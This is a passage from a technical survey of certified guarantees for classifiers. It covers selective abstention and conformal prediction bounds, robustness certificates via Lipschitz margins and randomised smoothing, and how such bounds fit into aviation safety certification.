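A classifier whose error is too high overall may still meet the requirement on the inputs it finds easy. A selective classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, for example by passing the input to a human. Its acceptance rate is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, looks for a threshold that accepts as many inputs as possible while keeping the selective error below a target:

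1. Fix the classifier, the confidence score, the target and $\delta$, and sort $m$ fresh labelled examples by confidence.
2. Place the threshold in the middle of the sorted list and accept every example at or above it.
3. Count the mistakes among the accepted examples and calculate the Clopper–Pearson limit, using $\delta/k$ in place of $\delta$, where $k$ is $\log_2 m$ rounded up.
4. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold; otherwise raise it. Repeat with the remaining half of the list, for $k$ rounds in all.

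The algorithm returns the last threshold and its limit. For a threshold fixed in advance, the accepted examples are an independent sample of the inputs the classifier would answer in use, so the formula for a plain test still applies to them.

Suppose a developer sets one threshold before looking at the labels, and the classifier makes two mistakes on 2,000 accepted examples. The upper limit on its selective error is 0.31%, as in the plain test. If the developer instead tries 20 preset thresholds and keeps the best after seeing the results, each limit's probability of failing must be at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The same two mistakes then give a limit of 0.51%, about 60% higher.

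Geifman and El-Yaniv applied their algorithm to image classifiers, using the softmax confidence as the score. They calibrated on half of each standard validation set and tested on the other half:

| Data and network | Target for the selective error | Acceptance rate on test images | Selective error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.13% |
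| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 48.8% | 4.74% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |

The CIFAR-10 network had an error of about 6.5% when it classified every image, and abstaining on a fifth of the images cut this to about a seventh of that figure. On ImageNet, meeting a 2% error target required abstaining on three quarters of the images.

The measured errors stayed below the printed limits in all 38 cases the paper reports, but those limits look too low for the stated 99.9% confidence. In the CIFAR-10 case, the network made about 31 mistakes on 3,911 accepted calibration images. With those counts, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 1.5%, or 1.3% without the division by $k$, but the printed limit is 0.99%. The proof also treats each threshold as fixed, although the search chooses it based on mistakes already counted. An auditor can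 avoid this problem by listing the thresholds beforehand and dividing $\delta$ among all of them.

A search can also avoid dividing $\delta$ among the thresholds. *Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a general framework for this, which includes testing a preset list in order, from strict to permissive, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can use the full $\delta$ because a false certificate requires passing the first threshold on the list whose selective error is really too high, and a single test allows this with a probability of at most $\delta$. With a target of 0.4%, a threshold with two mistakes in 2,000 passes this way if all stricter thresholds have passed, but it fails under the union bound over 20 thresholds. For this target, the strictest threshold must still accept at least 748 examples, even if it makes no mistakes.

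Splitting the labelled data also works. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares a union bound over a grid of thresholds with choosing one threshold on separate development data. The second method tests only one threshold on the certification data, so that test can use the full $\delta$, but the two data sets must be kept strictly separate. The original search is still used, for example in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

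### Sets of labels instead of silence

A classifier can output a set of several labels when it is unsure, instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction chooses these prediction sets so that they contain the correct label with a stated probability, called coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual version, which needs a trained classifier and a separate labelled calibration set.

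Each calibration example's score is one minus the probability that the classifier gives the correct label, so a high score means a bad prediction. With 999 calibration examples and a target coverage of 90%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the prediction set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. For an input with label probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, the set contains the first two labels.

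The proof is short. The new input and its correct label also have a score, though nobody can calculate it yet. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking of all the scores together. It falls among the lowest 900 with a probability of 90%, and in exactly those cases the set contains the correct label. In general, with $n$ calibration examples and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, and leaving ties aside,

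$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{the set contains the correct label})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The examples need not even be independent. It is enough that they are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates note that with 1,000 calibration examples, the coverage from any one set typically lies between 88% and 92%. Certifying one particular system requires a stronger guarantee, which a stricter threshold can provide. In the example, using the 916th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 900th gives at least 90% coverage with 95% probability over the draw of the calibration set.

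Coverage also differs from the selective error. Suppose the prediction sets for 1,000 inputs miss the correct label 100 times, and 700 of the sets contain a single label. All 100 misses may be among those 700, so an operator who acted only on single-label sets could be wrong about 14% of the time.

Conformal risk control extends the method from missed labels to other losses, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that a classifier misses. It limits the average of any bounded loss that never rises as the sets grow. With losses between 0 and 1, a target of 0.1 and 1,000 calibration examples, it picks the smallest sets whose average loss on the calibration data is at most 0.0991.

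A stricter threshold can, however, raise the selective error. If a classifier makes two mistakes in 100 accepted answers and a stricter threshold removes 50 correct ones, the selective error doubles from 2% to 4%. Testing a list of thresholds in order still works, because the proof does not assume that the error falls as the threshold rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives a guarantee from stability, which measures how little the result changes when the calibration data change slightly. It applies this to an algorithm that chooses the lowest threshold meeting the target.

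### The labels carry the guarantee

These guarantees hold even if the confidence score is a poor guide to whether the classifier is right. The binomial formula uses only the number of accepted examples and the number of mistakes among them, and the conformal proof uses only the ranks of the scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. A developer could use softmax confidence, the lead in a weighted vote or a random number as the score, and the limit would be equally valid as long as the developer fixed the score before drawing the labelled data.

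A poor score makes the result less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the scores are random, the prediction sets are random selections of labels, large enough to reach the required coverage. With ten labels and 90% coverage, the sets contain nine labels on average. A selective classifier with a random score has the same error at every threshold, so if its overall error is 6.5%, abstaining more often won't bring it below 1%.

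Real scores differ in the same way, though less drastically. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared softmax confidence with a score based on how much a network's output varies across repeated runs with dropout. With 60% of the images accepted, the selective error was about 10% for softmax confidence and over 20% for the dropout score. An operator who needed an error of 10% would have to abstain much more often with the dropout score.

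Abstention needs a good ranking of inputs but not calibration, as the overconfident classifier B in the earlier table illustrates. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds in experiments on CIFAR-100 that temperature scaling greatly lowers calibration error but does not bring selective classification closer to its best possible performance. Ensembles do bring it closer, because they change the order in which the classifier accepts inputs.

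A system could meet a limit on selective error by answering almost nothing, so the limit alone does not guarantee that the system is useful. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore certifies the selective error and the acceptance rate together.

### An average can hide a group

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always contain the correct label for people in group A and never for people in group B, coverage is exactly 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the system fails everyone in group B.

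The better guarantee, 90% coverage for every possible input, is impossible in any useful form without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) recounts that, when the prediction is a number, any method that achieved such coverage for every source of data would have to give infinitely wide prediction sets. It also recounts that requiring coverage on every subset above a certain size helps little, because the sets must still be at least as large as those of a trivial method. These limits arise because a finite sample contains no information about most individual inputs.

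For a few groups named in advance, calibrating each group separately solves the problem but requires more labels. In the earlier example, 2% of video frames contained a pedestrian in the car's path. To claim with 95% confidence that the error on such frames is below 1%, a tester needs 299 of them, all classified correctly. An ordinary random sample would need about 15,000 frames to include that many.

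Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many labels a certificate requires. Suppose the selective error must be below 10% and is really 5%. With 179 accepted examples, a classifier passes at the 95% confidence level if it makes at most 11 mistakes, which it has an 80% chance of doing. If 50 groups each need a certificate and the 5% risk of any false certificate is divided among them, each group needs 450 accepted examples, or 22,500 in total. The required number depends far more on the gap between the true error and the limit than on the number of groups. If the true error is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 accepted examples.

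Merging groups makes certificates easier to get but hides differences within the merged group. Priye and colleagues developed a planner that decides which groups to merge. In simulations, it raised the share of inputs covered by a certificate by an average of two percentage points over a random ordering of the groups, but the median gain was zero, so careful merging saves few labels.

Other methods change how groups are defined. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) replaces rigid group boundaries with calibration that adapts to the region around each input. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) considers coverage averaged over labels, which keeps common labels from dominating. It also shows how one prediction set can meet several coverage requirements at once by using the most demanding threshold.

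### Using the test data twice

The guarantee also fails if developers use the test data to choose or improve the classifier. Suppose 20 classifiers each have a true error of exactly 0.1%. Each has a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 2,995 examples. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and a developer who reports only that one cannot justify claiming 95% confidence. A union bound can correct for this if the 20 classifiers were fixed before testing, but it cannot easily do so if the developer looks at the mistakes, retrains and tests again, because the list of possible classifiers is then no longer known.

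Priye and colleagues list what must be fixed before the certification sample is drawn: the score, the division into groups, the order of the thresholds within each group and the source of the data. The classifier and any processing around it must also be fixed. In the work on mathematical reasoning, the guarantee covers a complete frozen system, from generating candidate answers to searching for proofs, so changing any step would require new labelled data.

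Even a procedure followed honestly can produce a misleading set of certificates. Haroon and Fleming (*Certified Safety Curation*, 2026) point out that such a guarantee bounds the probability of certifying an item that violates the limit, not the probability that a certified item violates it. If 100 classifiers with a true error of exactly 0.1% are each tested on separate data, about five will pass, and all five certificates will be false. Anyone judging a certificate should therefore know how many candidates failed.

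Haroon and Fleming's own method applies the same tests to training data for robots. It uses 200 labels per task to certify that at most 25% of a selected set of recorded runs were unsafe, and it issues no certificate if no threshold passes. It issued a certificate for four of 15 tasks. The certificate covers only the training data, and Haroon and Fleming measure the safety of the resulting robot controllers separately.

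### When the source changes

Every guarantee so far requires the labelled data to come from the same source as the inputs the classifier is used on. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a disease classifier calibrated on scans split evenly between infants and adults, then used where only 5% of scans come from infants. If its error rate is 0.1% on infants and 0.5% on adults, its average error rate rises from 0.30% to 0.48%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

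If the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, the developer can correct for the change by weighting. Each infant's scan now counts 0.1 times and each adult's 1.9 times, and weighted conformal prediction restores the guarantee. Weighting reduces the effective sample size, so 1,000 calibration scans count for about 552 by the usual measure. The method also assumes that the developer knows the weights. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends weighting to a wider range of losses, but leaves open a finite-sample guarantee for the case where the developer estimates the weights and also uses the data to choose the threshold.

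This gap is hard to close. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study systems that must answer at least a given share of the new inputs while keeping the selective error below a limit. They prove that if the weights are unknown and the only assumption is an upper limit on their size, no procedure can match the performance possible with known weights, however much data it has. A developer can make progress by assuming that the shift changes only the proportions of certain preset categories. In 1,024 simulated settings, Liu and colleagues obtained certificates in 583 when the weights were known, but in only eight when the weights were estimated under that assumption. None of these certificates was false. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, their procedure issued no certificate.

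Some systems look for a shift while they run. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which covers decisions made by language models, certifies one threshold on ordinary data and another on examples of shifted data. After an alarm, the system uses the stricter threshold, which makes it more cautious, but the proof still requires the new inputs to resemble one of the calibration sets. The 2025 work on selective classifiers also tested a cancer detector on images from a different hospital and found that such classifiers can make wrong predictions with high confidence after a shift.

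Fresh labels from actual use are a more direct remedy. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a system that requests labels for a random sample of recent inputs and calculates an upper limit on the selective error in that period. The limit is anytime-valid, meaning that the operator can check it after every new label without losing the guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for prediction sets calibrated on a growing data set, and extends it to shifted data if the weights that correct for the shift are given. Both methods need a continuing supply of correct labels.

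If the data changes slowly, the developer can give recent calibration examples more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates present a theorem that limits the loss of coverage to twice the weighted average distance between the old data sources and the present one. If that distance is 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, a 90% coverage target still guarantees at least 86% coverage. In practice, nobody knows the distance exactly.

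### When a margin is a safety buffer

Some recent papers use "margin" in a sense unrelated to a classifier's voting and output margins. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a margin is a buffer added to a constraint, such as extra pressure required in a water network. An optimiser searches for the cheapest design that satisfies a learned approximation of the constraint, and the buffer is meant to compensate for the approximation's errors. Conformal prediction can set the buffer's size.

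In the paper's experiments, a buffer that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the designs the optimiser returned. A simplified case shows why. Suppose designs are points in a square with coordinates $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, and a design is safe if $u + v$ is at most 1. The learned model ignores $u$ and requires only that $v$ be at most 1. For 90% coverage, the buffer must be about 0.9, so the optimiser may choose any design with $v$ up to 0.1. If the cheapest such design has $u = 1$ and $v = 0.1$, the optimiser returns an unsafe design every time.

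Raising the coverage does not fix this, because the optimiser can still favour designs that the buffer fails to cover. Weighting also fails when the returned designs lie exactly on the boundary of the permitted region, because random calibration points almost never fall there. Thind and colleagues instead check the safety of a sample of the designs that the optimiser returns. Buffers certified this way kept the rate of unsafe designs below the target on new problems from the same source.

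## Guarantees that a single prediction is stable

Testing a classifier on fresh labelled data can bound its average error rate, but not how a particular prediction responds to a small change in its input. For many trained networks, attackers can find a change to an image that is too small for a person to see but makes the network output a different label. Such changes rarely occur by chance, so a network can do well on ordinary test images and still be vulnerable to them. A margin can rule them out for a single input if the developer also has a bound on how fast the scores change as the input changes.

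### Dividing the margin by the sensitivity

Suppose that on an input $x$ the predicted label leads the runner-up by $M$. If the prediction is right, this lead is the output margin. Let $g$ be the score of the predicted label minus the score of any one rival, and suppose that $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input. For every change $\delta$, we then have

$$g(x+\delta)\;\ge\; g(x)-L\lVert\delta\rVert\;\ge\; M-L\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

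The right side is positive whenever $\lVert\delta\rVert < M/L$, so no rival can catch up within that distance and the label stays the same.

With $M = 4$ and $L = 20$, the radius is 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size could alter one value by 51 of 255 brightness levels, 100 values by five levels each, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by just under one level. As with the normalised margins discussed earlier, rescaling the scores does not change the radius, because $M$ and $L$ are multiplied by the same factor.

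Mathematicians call the smallest valid $L$ the Lipschitz constant. Once a developer has an upper bound on it, the certificate takes a single run of the network and needs neither labelled data nor any assumption about where the input came from. Without such a bound, we can't infer anything about stability from the margin. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a built-in limit on its sensitivity had a margin of only 0.34, but its label was certified not to change within a distance of about 0.24, more than three times as far.

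### Limiting the sensitivity of a deep network

Calculating the Lipschitz constant of a large network exactly is intractable. Checking directly whether any change up to a given size flips a label is also hard in general, and Brau and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Developers therefore usually bound each layer's Lipschitz constant separately and multiply the bounds. For a layer of weights, the bound is the spectral norm, so the same product of spectral norms appears in the 2017 margin bound.

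The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

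Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, measured how loose the layer-by-layer limit on the slope is for a small convolutional network. After ordinary training, the limit was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The median radius they could certify was 0.012, while an attack needed a median change of 0.97 to flip the label.

To fix this, they put the certificate into the training loss. Before computing the loss, the algorithm adds $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every score except the correct label's. $c$ is the radius the developer wants, and $L$ is the current limit for all the scores taken together, which the factor $\sqrt2$ converts into a limit for the difference between two of them. The loss is then low only if the correct label leads by more than $\sqrt2\,cL$. Enlarging the last layer's weights does not help, because $L$ grows by the same factor. After this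 training, the median certified radius was 1.02, slightly more than the change that had been enough to break the ordinary network.

On photographs of house numbers, the method lowered a larger network's accuracy from 98.3% to 96.4%, but raised its accuracy under an attack of size 0.5 from 21% to 55%. The median certified radius was only about 0.03. A stricter setting and a modified design raised the radius above 0.08, but lowered accuracy to 86%.

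Many newer networks limit the sensitivity by design. If every weight matrix is orthogonal, so that it only rotates or reflects its input, each layer preserves length. The product of the spectral norms is then exactly 1, and the weights do not loosen the bound. Keeping large matrices orthogonal throughout training used to take a lot of computation, and most such networks had no more than 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) makes each training step a small rotation, which keeps the matrices orthogonal except for small numerical errors that the algorithm corrects after each pass through the data. It also replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features. The paper reports a network with two billion parameters trained this way.

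### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes it possible to certify predictions without analysing the network's layers at all. Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the looser guarantees of earlier papers with a tight one. The method turns the network into a new, smoothed classifier, whose label for an input is the one the network gives most often when random noise disturbs that input. The noise adds to each pixel value an independent draw from a bell curve with spread $\sigma$. To certify an input, the procedure works as follows:

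1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most frequent label.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit $p$ on the label's true share with 99.9% confidence, using the same binomial reasoning as in a test on fresh data.
4. If $p$ is above one half, report the label with a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

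$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share $p$ of the area under the curve lies. For $p = 0.99$ it is 2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from asking how much of the label's share a shift of the input could destroy. If the input moves by a distance $d$, its cloud of noisy copies moves too, but the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues prove that, among all networks that give the label to a share $p$ of the copies around the original input, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that network, the share after the shift is

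$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the worst-case network still gives the label to 63% of noisy copies after the input shifts by 1, and to half of them after a shift of 1.16. Every other network gives the label to at least as large a share, so it stays in the majority for any shift smaller than 1.16. Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ and $\sigma$ alone, because the network being tested might be the worst case.

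Smoothing is another way of dividing a margin by a sensitivity. Brau and colleagues explain that applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to a label's share gives a score that changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of change in the input, whatever the network. In the example, the leading label has a score of 2.33 and all other labels together have −2.33, so the margin is 4.65. The margin changes by at most $2/\sigma = 4$ per unit, and 4.65/4 is again 1.16.

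The theorem guarantees that if the true share is at least $p$, the smoothed classifier keeps its label everywhere within the radius. Only the estimate of $p$ is statistical, and it has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. That chance comes from the random noise. Because the developer generates the noise, the draws are independent and come from the right distribution, whereas someone testing on collected data has to assume both.

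The 0.1% risk applies to each input separately, so we should expect up to ten false certificates among 10,000 inputs. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. But roughly doubling the number of noisy copies can reduce the risk a thousandfold. If all the copies receive the same label, establishing a share of 0.99 takes 688 copies at 99.9% confidence and 1,375 at 99.9999% confidence.

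Certificates without a statistical part can also be false, because the programs that calculate them make rounding errors and may have bugs. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of a method called GloRo while formally verifying a different certification program. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although label-changing perturbations of that size existed for almost all of them. A common method for estimating spectral norms approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues also caution that with the low-precision arithmetic of LipNeXt, the validity of $L$ depends on the numerical accuracy of the whole training process.

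The stronger objection to smoothing is that it takes so much computation. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 noisy copies. Even if all the copies agree, the certified radius with $\sigma = 0.5$ cannot exceed about 1.9. Predicting without certifying a radius is faster, at 0.15 seconds for 100 copies, but with so few copies the classifier abstained on 12% of the images. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can also force the classifier to abstain by making the vote nearly even.

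### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test examples that a classifier labels correctly and can certify at a given radius. The table combines the smoothing results of Cohen and colleagues with figures that Hu and colleagues report for networks of limited sensitivity. None of these networks was trained on artificially generated images.

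| Method | Data | Radius | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| BRONet, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| BRONet, 2025 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
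| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt, the billion-parameter network of 2026, was still nearly 15 points behind the smoothing results of 2019 in certified accuracy. The smoothing results come from only 500 test images, but the sampling error is only about two points. LipNeXt certifies an image in one run of the network, while smoothing needs 100,000. LipNeXt's two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks, and training for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points.

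Adding artificial training images raises certified accuracy. With them, LipNeXt reached 81.7% on CIFAR-10, and BRONet reached 40.7% on ImageNet, almost as high as LipNeXt reached there without them. However, the gain per added image shrinks as the training set grows. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

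Smoothing has also improved since 2019, mainly because researchers now use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, to clean the noisy copies before classifying them. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that beats every method in an earlier ImageNet benchmark except the diffusion-based ones, and runs nine to twelve times faster than those.

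### Certificates for language models

Most language models are transformers, and their central component, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope can grow without limit, as the slope of $x^2$ does. Designers have to replace or rescale this product to bound the slope.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) indicates how much accuracy a transformer can lose under such a bound. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a sensitivity below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% of an ordinary model required raising the bound to $10^{264}$. A lead of 4 would then certify a radius of $4\times10^{-264}$. The true sensitivity may be far lower, but the certified radius must be calculated from the proven bound.

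Smaller classifiers that screen text are easier to certify. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studies a linear classifier that reads a comment one token at a time and updates an internal state. An attacker may shift every coordinate of every token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token, by up to $\delta$. The uncertainty in the state then stays below

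$$\frac{\delta\,\lVert B\rVert}{1-\lVert A\rVert},$$

provided that $\lVert A\rVert$ is less than 1. Here $\lVert A\rVert$ limits how much of the old uncertainty survives each step and $\lVert B\rVert$ how much each new token adds. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lVert B\rVert = 1$, the limit is 0.1 if $\lVert A\rVert$ is 0.9. If $\lVert A\rVert$ is 1.1, the corresponding limit grows to about 1,400 after 100 tokens.

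A training penalty that pushed $\lVert A\rVert$ below 1 raised the certified share of correctly classified toxic and harmless comments from 41% to 59%. Small margins were the main obstacle to certifying the rest. The proof covers only this simple linear classifier, not the larger jailbreak detector in the same paper.

Thapliyal also found that logistic regression on the average of the token embeddings detected jailbreaks at least as well as that detector. Thapliyal presents certification as the detector's advantage, but logistic regression is easy to certify because it is linear. If every coordinate shifts by at most $\delta$, the score changes by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so the shift can't flip a prediction whose score is larger than that in absolute value.

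It is also unclear what a distance between embeddings means for text, since users and attackers change words rather than coordinates. Brau and colleagues describe an approach that measures distance in edits, which lets a single run of the classifier certify its label against a stated number of insertions, deletions and replacements. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) derives certificates for larger models, but against random changes such as typos and altered formatting. These certificates hold with a stated probability over the random changes, so they do not cover the worst change an attacker could find.

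### Stable is not the same as correct

Calculating $M/L$ doesn't use the correct label, so a confidently wrong prediction can have a large certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that if training requires an extremely large radius, the best solution is a classifier that ignores its input. Such a classifier always predicts the same label, so its radius is infinite.

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but like any average it can hide failures on a group of inputs where errors are dangerous. In the earlier example, where 2% of video frames show a pedestrian in the car's path, a classifier that always outputs "no pedestrian" would have a certified accuracy of 98% at every radius.

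The changes that a certificate covers may also differ from those that occur in practice. A radius of 1 on ImageNet covers turning one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum. It does not cover brightening a whole photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by ten levels out of 255, which hardly alters what a person sees but is a change of length 15. Rain, a dirty lens or a slightly different camera angle can easily exceed the radius too. In text, a single edit such as deleting "not" can reverse the meaning, so a classifier that keeps the same label after the edit may be wrong.

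Finally, each certificate covers only the area around one input, and the next input may lie close to a boundary. If $L$ is known, an operator can calculate the radius for each input as it arrives and abstain when the radius is too small. This works even if an attacker has already altered the input. If the certified radius around the altered input is 0.2 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the original would have received the same label. But the operator cannot tell from past certificates how often future inputs will have a large enough radius. Estimating that requires a sample of the inputs the classifier receives in use, and the estimate holds only while the source of those inputs stays the same.

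## What safety certification requires

Regulators usually approve the aircraft, car or medical device that contains a classifier, rather than the classifier alone, so a limit on the classifier's error is only one part of a larger safety argument. Aviation is the most useful case because the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has commissioned calculations of generalisation bounds for aviation tasks.

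### From a hazard to a permitted failure rate

A safety requirement begins with a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. Consider a drone that uses a camera and a classifier to look for other aircraft. The classifier might miss an aircraft on a collision course, or it might report one that isn't there and make the drone swerve. Engineers judge how severe the consequences of each hazard could be, and the severity determines how often the hazard may occur. The guidance to CS-25.1309, a European certification rule for the systems of large aeroplanes, uses this scale:

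| Severity | Typical consequence | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers then divide the permitted rate among the parts of the system. Suppose the drone has to meet the strictest limit and encounters an aircraft on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours. The classifier misses 1% of these aircraft, and a separate radio receiver overlooks one in 1,000 of those that the classifier misses. The rate at which the drone fails to notice a threat is then

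$$10^{-4}\times10^{-2}\times10^{-3}=10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}.$$

The requirement must also state the conditions in which the system may operate, such as daylight, a minimum visibility and a particular camera. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, and the approval applies only within them. The developer must document the requirements, data and tests well enough for an independent body to check the argument for mistakes.

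For ordinary avionics software, the standard DO-178C sets levels of rigour according to the severity of the failures that the software could cause, and the evidence does not include a measured failure rate. At the strictest levels, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This method works poorly for a neural network because its behaviour comes from training data as well as from code, so no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as recognising a glider.

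### Learning assurance

EASA first examined this problem with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on neural networks. Their first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing guidance system as its example. EASA described the resulting report as a first major step towards defining "learning assurance", the equivalent for trained models of the established avionics development process.

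A second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, used the example of a camera system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes the process that came out of both projects. Developers derive requirements for the data and the model from those of the whole system, collect and label the data, choose performance measures and candidate designs, and train the model. They evaluate it on test data, then convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and check it again. A separate review confirms that the data met the requirements and that the developers used the data correctly throughout.

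In this process, evaluation on test data should yield a guarantee of performance and a list of known failures, both of which go into the safety assessment. The first project covered how such a guarantee would work with runtime monitoring and filtering. A runtime monitor checks during flight whether the inputs still fit the distribution identified during development. Filtering combines successive outputs, so that an error on one frame need not affect the aircraft's course. Cima and colleagues call the check on the inputs an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. They also treat estimates of the network's uncertainty as part of the safety assessment, because a filter needs them to weight each output.

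Converting a network to run on the aircraft's hardware can invalidate an earlier guarantee. For example, rounding the network's weights may change the label on any input where the top two scores are close. If developers can show that the conversion changes no score by more than 0.05, every input on which the top label leads by more than 0.1 keeps its label, and they can concentrate their checks on inputs with smaller leads.

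The two projects produced a process and worked examples, but no product approval. Their second report states that it should not create expectations about future certification. Daedalean had a commercial interest in finding a workable route to certification.

### What the bounds came to on aviation tasks

EASA's guidance for machine learning sets objectives for developers, including providing quantifiable guarantees of generalisation and checking them against test results. EASA commissioned a two-year study, MLEAP, from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to find out how developers could meet such objectives. The study's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), presents the contractors' views, which are not necessarily EASA's.

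The contractors first trained six networks, with 570,000 to 22 million parameters, on FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing images. They then calculated nine bounds on the gap between the average training loss and the average loss on new data. These included bounds based on the size of the weights, three PAC-Bayes bounds, a bound for compressed networks that divides by the margin, and bounds based on how little the result changes when the training data change. The loss was cross-entropy, which is 2.3 for a network that gives all ten labels the same probability.

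After training, the measured gap was at most 0.4, while the bounds ranged from 1.2 to 147. One bound was 11 for every network because the contractors had assumed that, in all of them, replacing one training image changes the loss on any image by at most 0.2. To bring that bound down to 0.4, they would have had to show that the change is at most about 0.00024.

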